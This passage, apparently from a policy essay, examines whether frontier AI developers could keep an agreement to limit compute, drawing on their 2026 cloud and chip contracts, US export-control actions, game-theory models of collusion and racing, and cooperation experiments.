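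Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Musk said the short notice was SpaceX's idea and wrote that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point" (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told regulators in June and in October, and shows that the deal has grown. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. The earliest either side can give notice is January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX could have its machines back by early April and the end of May, respectively.

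Ending SpaceX's agreements to supply Anthropic with computing capacity would hurt Anthropic but would not reduce the amount of AI training in the world. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

Anthropic's contracts with the three big clouds are much harder to leave. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts from Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the exit terms.

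| Landlord | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel any part that Microsoft has not delivered |
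| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from January or March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three cloud minimums whether or not it uses the machines. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, they come to about $34 billion a year, compared with about $37 billion a year for SpaceX at the full rate. SpaceX, the landlord that can leave soonest, may therefore be Anthropic's largest in 2027, although Anthropic could well spend more than the minimum with the other three.

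These terms cover when Anthropic can leave, but much less is public about when a cloud company could suspend Anthropic's service. Cloud providers usually reserve the right to suspend customers who stop paying or break their rules. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, lists the 33 exhibits to the prospectus. They include a chip lease and several financing agreements but no cloud hosting contract, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial documents it filed.

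Anthropic seems to take the danger seriously. It warned investors that its suppliers are also competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It has spent years building software that assigns work to four makes of chip across its suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them. It has also begun leasing data centers for its sole use, at $125.2 billion in rent over five years, though outside partners will still provide the buildings and power and manage the sites.

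Some of the owners have no role in AI development. In June, Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, described a plan for a financing vehicle to borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. At the time, there was no confirmation that the deal had closed. If it did, the legal owner of a large amount of frontier compute is a shell company that must pay interest to its lenders.

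#### What the investors can and can't do

Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, but these give them little power to stop its work because the stock that Anthropic's business partners hold is mostly non-voting. Google bought about $10 billion of new shares and Amazon about $5 billion, under agreements signed in March and April 2026, and these shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that its seven founders control has 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors.

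The loans and promises of further money probably give the suppliers more influence. Zinner reports that Google has offered up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps tied to milestones for Anthropic's compute capacity. An agreement that held down Anthropic's revenue or its number of chips could therefore cost it up to $35 billion in financing while it still had to make its minimum payments.

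People outside these contracts can sometimes stop a cluster too. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought to shut down the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, alleging that SpaceX was running them without the required permits, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost. The suit put part of Anthropic's computing supply at risk.

### OpenAI and its landlords

OpenAI's position is similar, with Microsoft in a larger role. OpenAI also rents computing from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, which it added in 2025, and Amazon, which it signed with in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. At some sites the chain of companies is longer. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built the data center, Oracle leases it and fills it with chips, and OpenAI uses them.

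Microsoft is OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its main investors. It received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of serving customers) and nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors. Until October 2025, Microsoft also had some say over where else OpenAI could buy computing, because it held a right of first refusal over new contracts. It gave up that right when OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

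Microsoft seems to be the only supplier large enough to slow OpenAI down on its own, and I doubt it could stop OpenAI. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off today, the damage would be severe, because OpenAI could not easily replace that much capacity in a market where rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. But OpenAI would still have four other large suppliers, and it could concentrate its remaining capacity on a single training run.

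Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's models on machines that OpenAI does not control. OpenAI's signature alone would be enough for an agreement that it stop training. If the agreement also limited how much computing goes into running finished models, Microsoft and Amazon would have to sign as well.

### The chip supply chain

Further up the supply chain there are fewer companies, and they answer to only a few governments.

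| Step | Companies | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, and Google and Amazon for their own chips | United States |
| Manufacturing them | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea for the first two, United States for Micron |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |

Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it working. A leading AI chip is of little use without this memory. Using chips from several designers protects Anthropic if Nvidia stops supplying it, but not if TSMC stops production, because TSMC manufactures Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's.

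The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have direct authority over the main suppliers, and the United States also claims some authority over suppliers in the other three countries. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American license if American technology or software went into making it. The rule covers TSMC, and since December 2024 American controls on memory for China have also covered the South Korean makers. The Dutch government decides where ASML may sell, and it has never licensed the most advanced machines for China.

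None of these suppliers can stop a run already under way. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch, and a working cluster does not need TSMC's permission to keep operating. New clusters would keep opening for some months after a cut-off, as owners installed chips they had already bought. The effect would grow over time. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, if a developer got no new chips for a year, its compute would fall to a third of its former level relative to rivals that kept pace with global growth.

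That makes the supply chain a poor way to respond to an imminent dangerous training run, though it may be useful against those who refuse to sign an agreement. It is also of little use against American developers unless the US government wants to use it. Taiwan could legally restrict TSMC's exports to the United States, but its dependence on American military support gives it a strong reason not to.

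### The American government's intervention in June 2026

In early June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order did not create a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so, because it did not rely on an existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one.

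The government then went much further with a power it already had, export controls. On June 12, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Export controls govern what foreigners may receive, and the Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But Anthropic withdrew the models for Americans too, probably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. It restored them on July 1.

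OpenAI followed on June 26, when it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Within two weeks, the government had held back the newest models of two rival companies without needing any agreement between them.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, called the result an involuntary licensing system for frontier models. Conner came to a similar view in October. The administration had reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in comments relayed by PYMNTS.

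The episode is good evidence that one state can act on several firms quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a training run. The controls applied to finished models, and export law does not obviously cover a company that trains a model in Indiana and keeps it there. The government would probably need a new law from Congress to order every American developer to stop training.

A developer that agrees to slow down wants to know that its rivals face the same limit. A published rule that applied to all five developers would give it that assurance. In June, however, the government acted under unpublished rules, stopping Anthropic first and asking something milder of OpenAI two weeks later. Axios described American AI policy as a series of case-by-case interventions in single companies. Secret decisions of this kind do not assure developers that their rivals face the same limit. They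 would not reassure China either, since an administration that can lift a restriction after 19 days can also lift one it has promised to keep.

### Whether these ties help or hinder an agreement

Rivals that depend on each other might be able to hold each other to a deal. For example, SpaceX could threaten to evict Anthropic if Anthropic broke a promise to limit training. Scarce compute makes this threat more believable, because SpaceX could quickly find another tenant and would lose little money, while Anthropic would struggle to find another cluster of that size. From 2027, SpaceX could give notice without having to prove that Anthropic had broken the contract.

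But the threat of eviction works only against a single developer that breaks an agreement the others keep. If the next tenant is free to train whatever it likes, eviction just moves the work to another developer. Eviction would also fail to punish Anthropic if Google or Amazon then rented it capacity. To prevent this, the owners would have to agree not to rent to an evicted developer, which could itself break antitrust law.

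On a gloomier reading, every tie adds someone who loses money when AI slows down. SpaceX is the clearest case. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that the company now gets more than half its revenue from Anthropic and Google. According to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Together with Anthropic's full rate, that is about $12 billion a quarter, against total revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Under a general limit on compute, there would be no replacement tenants, and SpaceX could lose much of this income within months. Musk has suggested that renting out compute may be more profitable than developing new AI. If SpaceX stopped developing AI for that reason, there would be one fewer developer in the race,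 but SpaceX would have just as much reason to want the race to continue.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft are better protected because they are owed minimum payments, so most of the cost of a limit would at first fall on Anthropic. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026 and $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have paid that year's commitments without any revenue from customers, leaving aside its other costs. A longer pause would be harder to cover. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If it ran out of money, the three cloud companies would lose money too.

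The size of these losses depends on what the agreement limits. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. If an agreement limited only training, developers could use many of the idle chips to serve paying customers, and the landlords might lose very little. That shift would not avoid the losses from a cap on the total number of chips, and chip makers and lenders would also oppose such a cap.

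Present contracts give more support to the pessimistic reading for a general limit, and to the optimistic reading for punishing a single firm that breaks a limit everyone else is keeping. A landlord that would lose revenue under a limit still has no veto over it. Anthropic could stop training without Amazon's agreement, and Congress could bind both companies without their consent. Landlords can, however, lobby against a limit or decline to enforce it.

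A government could also legally require data center owners to enforce a compute agreement. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access already does something like this for data centers with Chinese customers. A similar rule for domestic tenants would let the government use the owners' control of the machines without requiring the owners to negotiate with one another.

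## What game theory says about the number of players

Four kinds of formal model are relevant to compute agreements: models of firms fixing prices, rivals spending to win a prize, teams racing to build a dangerous technology, and countries signing a treaty. In these models, smaller groups are usually better at restraining themselves, but each result depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI developers.

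### Repeated price competition

Firms that sell the same product would all earn more if they kept prices high, but each can win every customer by charging slightly less. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out the simplest case, with n identical firms that see one another's prices at the end of each period. Suppose they agree to split the monopoly profit M equally. Each keeps its price high as long as the others do, and if anyone cheats, they all sell at cost from then on, a threat game theorists call a grim trigger.

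Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar of profit next period is worth today. A firm that keeps the deal earns M/n in every period, which is worth M/(n(1 − δ)) today. A firm that cheats takes all of M once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the deal pays at least as well if

M / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The threshold rises because a bigger group divides the profit more ways, while the amount a cheat can take stays the same. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, begins its list of relevant factors with the number of competitors.

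These thresholds are easy to meet if rivals notice cheating quickly, because a period is the time a firm can cheat before it is punished. At an annual discount rate of 10%, a dollar received in a month is worth $0.992 today, so a deal could hold among up to 126 firms if cheating were caught within a month. If cheating stayed hidden for two years, the dollar would be worth $0.83, and the deal could hold among at most five firms. The number of parties therefore matters most when verification is slow.

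One difference between AI developers and these firms undermines the result. In the price game, rivals can always win back what a cheat has taken. A developer that secretly broke a limit on compute might gain a lead that nobody could ever close. Suppose a cheat has a probability q of capturing the whole market for good, and otherwise faces the usual punishment. The condition becomes

δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

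If q is 30%, two firms can keep the deal as long as δ is at least 0.71, but five cannot keep it however patient they are. If q is above 50%, two firms can't keep it either. (A race with a known final date is worse still. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last period, so nobody fears punishment in the period before it, and the deal unravels back to the start.)

The risk of disaster, by contrast, discourages cheating, because a cheat would suffer from the disaster too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could strike at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

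The outcome depends on the effective hazard, roughly the average rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced. When it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and all-out racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the same two firms could end up either racing or pacing, depending on what each expected the other to do.

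Firms can also hide what they have built until they deploy it, and a longer delay gives a firm that cheats more time to pull ahead. Solving Fudenberg and Koh's equations with the same values and a constant hazard shows that the longest delay at which pacing still holds is about three times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.7. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds for any delay. The model has only two firms, so it cannot show what a third would do. It also assumes that both firms know how large the hazard is. Real developers disagree about this, and one that privately thought the hazard was small would presumably race.

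### Spending to win a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest has no agreement in it. Each of n players spends some effort x on winning a prize worth V, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort X. One more unit of effort adds V(X − x)/X² to a player's expected winnings and costs 1, so each player keeps spending until the two are equal. If all the players are alike, X is nx, and

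V(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1.

Each player therefore spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

| Players | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.25V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.11V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V | 0.04V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 0.01V |

When there are fewer players, each races harder, as critics of the small-numbers argument say, but the total effort is smaller. Two players are therefore better than five if every developer adds its own risk, but worse if only the fastest developer can cause a disaster, because the fastest puts in 0.25V instead of 0.16V.

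Players race less when they are unevenly matched. Suppose one leader faces four rivals for whom each unit of effort costs three times as much. The leader then puts in 0.21V of effort and each rival about 0.02V, for a total of 0.31V. Two equal players would each put in more effort than this leader, and together they would put in more than all five. The leading AI developers are fairly evenly matched, so they are likely to race harder than unequal developers would.

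A truce would save two players 0.25V each and five players 0.16V each, so the smaller group has more to gain per member. But once everyone else has stopped, a token effort wins the whole prize. If the contest were repeated every period, and any breach set off full competition permanently, the truce would hold for discount factors of at least n/(n + 1), which is 0.67 for two players and 0.83 for five. The smaller group's advantage is only about half as large as in the price game, because two players whose truce collapses still earn 0.25V each in every round, so the threat of a breakdown deters them less.

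Effort in Tullock's contest is costly but harms nobody. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, and getting there earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. With two labs, each puts 11% of its compute into this research and the probability of catastrophe is 53%. With three labs the figures are 50% and 75%, and with four or five they are 95% and 81%. These figures describe a scenario, and the 75% is a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement.

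In Gan's model, labs race harder as others join, the opposite of what happens in Tullock's contest. This is mainly because of how Gan counts the danger. In the main version, adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given speed, so each lab's own research accounts for a smaller part of it. Gan measures the pressure to race by the cut in hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. This rises from 5.0% a month for two labs to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. In an alternative version, each lab brings a fixed danger of its own, and the number of labs makes little difference to how hard each one races. Gan's formula then gives 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The total risk still rises with the number of labs in Gan's examples, because more labs could cause a disaster.

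*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead assumes that an industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, a larger share of it goes to speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though the expected value of winning has become negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

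In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make the technology safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety. With so few firms, a compute cap that reduced their resources could therefore slow them down but make the system they eventually built more dangerous.

### Teams that can win by cutting safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between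 them, so when e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters. A team can overtake almost any rival by skimping on safety when μ is small, but a weak team stays behind whatever it does when μ is large.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and now has ε more risk of disaster when it does. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

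s = μ / (en),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. The probability of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1:

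| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 10, two teams | μ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams raise the danger in most of these cases. They lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams cut safety, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When every team's skill is public, the leader can keep its safety level as high as its margin over the second team divided by e. At that level, the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake the leader that it prefers to lose. The top two of five teams tend to be closer in skill than two teams alone, so the leader takes more risk.

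Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 0.4, two teams cause a disaster 82% of the time if each knows only its own capability, and 73% of the time if each knows both.

The model does not test verification, because its teams have made no agreement that anyone could check. They become reckless when they learn how close their rivals are. An inspector who counted chips would reveal something about both compliance and how close the teams are to one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the same model with pledges to share the profits of success, and finds that more information often makes firms more willing to join.

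The assumption that fits AI least well is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result of a race between two states. If neither knows its capability, each chooses a safety level of

s = μ / (2ηD),

or 1 if that is smaller. Here η is enmity, and D measures how reliably the stronger performer wins. With no luck at all D is 1, and the formula is the one that Armstrong and colleagues found for two teams. If luck brings D down to a half, the safety level in the earlier example rises from 0.5 to 1 and the risk of disaster disappears. Luck also changes the effect of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge unless small leads are very likely to decide the race.

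### Treaties that nobody can enforce

Some countries or firms may sign an agreement while others stay outside and enjoy its benefits. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) built two models of this problem for countries that share a resource and have no authority above them. In both models, treaties achieve little when very many countries share the resource.

Barrett (1999) notes that many such problems, in their basic form, resemble the prisoner's dilemma, and a version with a single yes-or-no choice is enough to show why large treaties fall apart. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 1 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. No country would cut alone. If k countries cut together, each gains 0.4k − 1, so a coalition needs at least three members. With exactly three, each gains 0.2 and knows that the others would stop cutting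 if it left. With four, each gains 0.6, but one could leave while the other three continued, and gain 1.2 without cutting its own pollution. The treaty therefore shrinks back to three members.

A stable treaty has three signatories, however many countries there are. If there are three countries, they all sign and the treaty achieves the full gain from cooperation. If there are five, it achieves 60% of that gain, and if there are twenty, 15%.

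Coalitions are also smaller when there is more to gain. With twenty countries and a benefit of 0.4, full cooperation would be worth 7 to each country, but only three would sign. With a benefit of 0.06, full cooperation would be worth only 0.2 to each, but seventeen would sign, because a smaller group would lose more than it gained by cooperating. When the benefit is large, a few members are enough to make the treaty worthwhile, so the other countries can stay out.

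Barrett's second model is a repeated game with a stricter test for threats. After a breach, the countries must still prefer punishing the cheat to forgiving it and starting again. The grim trigger fails this test because everyone would gain by going back to the deal. The price-fixing thresholds may therefore be too optimistic. In a group of two or three, punishing a cheat means ending a pact everyone depends on, so the temptation to forgive could be strong.

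The comparison with pollution agreements is weakest when one party stays out. Three countries that cut pollution do some good even if two others don't, but if three of five AI developers slowed down, the other two might still build the dangerous system, and the restraint would have achieved little. This could make a complete agreement easier to keep. If any single holdout ruins the benefit, each party knows that leaving would end the agreement and that it would lose the benefit too. But this holds only if leaving doesn't offer a good chance at the rewards of building the system first. Needing everyone to take part also lets any party, even the smallest, block the agreement.

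*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, although threats to impose powerful ones may not be credible. Refusing to sell chips to countries that don't sign would be one such restriction.

The economist Mancur Olson gave a simpler reason to favor small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A member of a small group receives a large share of any common benefit, so it may be willing to pay the whole cost itself. One of five equal members gets 20% of the benefit, so it would pay the whole cost if the total benefit to the group were more than five times that cost. With fifty equal members, the benefit would have to be more than fifty times the cost. This argument applies best to things that one party can buy for everyone, such as safety research or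 tools for verification. It applies less well to restraint, since a developer cannot slow down on behalf of its rivals.

### How close the rivals are

Tullock's contest with unequal players and the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues both support the view that competitors race hardest when they are nearly equal. In later models, however, a gap between competitors is more dangerous than a tie under some conditions.

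In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it will gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, but it becomes more careful as it catches up.

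The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) can produce a similar result. Two countries either race or observe a moratorium, and a racing country has a safety level of 0.85. A variable W, between 0 and 1, measures how much better it is to win than to lose. This example also assumes that a disaster is worth 0 to both countries, that only the winner can cause one, and that luck plays a small part (0.1 on the model's scale). Two evenly matched countries would then both keep the moratorium as long as W was below about 0.39. If one country was far enough ahead to win 88% of the time under a moratorium, the leader would keep it at any W, but the laggard would break it once W passed 0.22. Under these assumptions, a gap makes the moratorium harder to keep because the laggard would break it at a lower W than evenly matched countries would.

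A leader might be able to persuade such a laggard to stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this pact works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

First-mover advantages are part of what makes a close race dangerous, but in some markets it is better to move second. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can push firms to deploy too early, especially if their systems are technically alike. It can also make them wait too long, because each would rather learn from a rival's experiment than run its own. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings immediately, all labs would be exactly level and would slow to the pace that a joint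 rule would set, because none could get ahead by hurrying. A close race is dangerous in these models when a lab can still pull ahead.

### The assumptions that matter more than the number

Gan's race between three labs allows a rough comparison, because it starts from the same numbers each time and changes one thing.

| Change to the three-lab race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
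| One lab fewer | 53% |
| A head start counts half as much toward the prize | 49% |
| A head start does not count toward the prize at all | 12% |
| One rule sets the speed of all three labs | 6% |

Removing one competitor helps about as much as making the contest half as decisive. Removing the reward for speed helps far more, even with three labs competing. The ranking of these changes depends on the scenario, and Gan shows that their effects are not additive. Removing the reward for speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and a joint rule, but only 39% if the labs already account for all the danger they cause.

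The number of players affects what one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. In Gan's model with N labs, a little restraint by one lab makes its rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a lab's stake. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than 3 times the rest with three labs and more than 15 times with five. Below these levels, the rivals speed up. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down whenever one firm makes a believable commitment to do so. But even in Gan's three-lab case, a lab that slowed all the way to the joint pace would reduce the risk only to 57%.

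Most of the recent models have exactly two players, so there is less evidence on how the number of players matters than this variety of models suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that its main result would hold with more players, but leaves the formal treatment to later work.

Whether a deal can last in a game theory model depends most on the assumptions about how quickly the parties detect cheating and whether a cheater can win permanently. Ten firms could easily keep an agreement if they could check one another every month and were bargaining over profits that came in every year. Two firms could not keep one if either had a 60% chance of winning everything before the other noticed, unless both also feared that the winner would cause a disaster.

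## Laboratory experiments on group size and cooperation

Game theory can identify agreements that a group could keep, but people may still fail to reach them. Economists test this by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play games in groups of different sizes. In market experiments, two players often cooperate to some extent, but four hardly cooperate at all unless they can talk to each other. When experimenters change the payoffs, the effect of group size can shrink, disappear or reverse.

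### Markets in which nobody can talk

In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 81 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. Two firms earn the most together if each makes 20 units, but each could then gain by making more. The equilibrium is about 27 units each, where neither firm can gain by changing its output alone. With four firms, the cooperative output is 10 each and the equilibrium is 16. Experimenters measure collusion by how far output stays below the equilibrium.

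Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent, and groups of three produced roughly the equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five never colluded and usually produced at least that much.

Later work supports this pattern. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined the published experiments in a meta-analysis and added two of their own, with 368 participants. Collusion was lower with three firms than with two, and lower again with four, whether the firms chose prices or quantities. *Tacit Collusion*, another meta-study, found little sign that journals had favored experiments with the expected result.

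More time helps pairs cooperate but doesn't seem to help larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 periods, whereas most experiments last a few dozen. Pairs slowly came to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

### What talking changes

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had 168 students in Exeter set prices in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. Each firm chose a whole-number price from 0 to 100, and the cheapest firm served all 300 customers, with no production costs. Everyone then saw all the prices. In most markets, the students first played 29 rounds without communicating. They then played 24 more with the same rivals, and before each round they could chat by typed message for a minute but could not make binding promises.

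| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Rise | Discount factor that collusion needs in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 0.88 |

After round 20 of each part, the game continued with a probability of five in six, which acts as a discount factor of 0.83. At that value, the repeated-game condition allows collusion among four firms but not among eight. However, the price collapsed to 6 when four firms could not talk, while eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that could not. The condition therefore predicted these groups' results poorly, and the opportunity to talk mattered more than the number of firms.

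Prices rose in all 24 of these markets once the firms could talk. It is less certain exactly how prices with talk fell as the number of firms increased from two to eight, because there were only six markets of each size and they varied a great deal. When Fonseca and Normann compared market sizes in pairs, the only statistically clear difference with talk was between two firms and eight.

Larger groups also recovered from a breakdown less often. Once the price had dropped below 99, it stayed there in the next round 81% of the time with two firms, 88% with four and 95% with eight. Prices in eight-firm markets also fell over time, averaging about 39 in the last five rounds.

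Six other groups of four talked during the first part of the experiment and played the second in silence. Their average price was 89 in the first part and 67 in the second, compared with 6 for groups that had never talked. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because groups that played both parts in silence averaged less than 6 in the second.

Four firms gained more from talking than two did, because two could already coordinate fairly well without it. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) argue in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that firms that can coordinate silently have less reason to set up a cartel, so the industries where collusion is easiest may not have the most cartels. By the same reasoning, four or five AI developers may be too many to restrain themselves by watching one another, but few enough to gain a lot from an explicit agreement.

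### Changing only the number of players

In most of these markets, adding a firm also changes what each firm can earn by cooperating or cheating. To separate this effect from that of group size itself, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) made each firm's profit depend on its rivals' average output instead of their total in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. This kept the cooperative output, the equilibrium output and the profit from each the same for two, three and four firms.

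The study's 360 participants played 20 rounds. In the ordinary version, pairs produced 2% more than the equilibrium amount and groups of four produced 30% more. In the adjusted version, pairs averaged 98% of the equilibrium amount, groups of three 99% and groups of four 100%, and these differences were not statistically significant. Reversing the numbers that stood for high and low output changed behavior more than adding a firm did.

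This is weaker evidence against a number effect than it looks, because even the pairs barely colluded on average, leaving little cooperation for a third firm to disrupt. The game also had a fixed end, and theory rules out stable collusion in such games. Individual firms in pairs did choose a collusive output more often, in 5.8 of the 20 rounds compared with 3.0 in groups of four, but they also made more extreme competitive choices.

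*Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) also held the main payoffs fixed, but used a game in which lasting cooperation was possible. Its 142 participants played 21 short games in changing groups of two, three, four, six or nine. In the basic version, everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if nobody did, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. Players could switch at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average.

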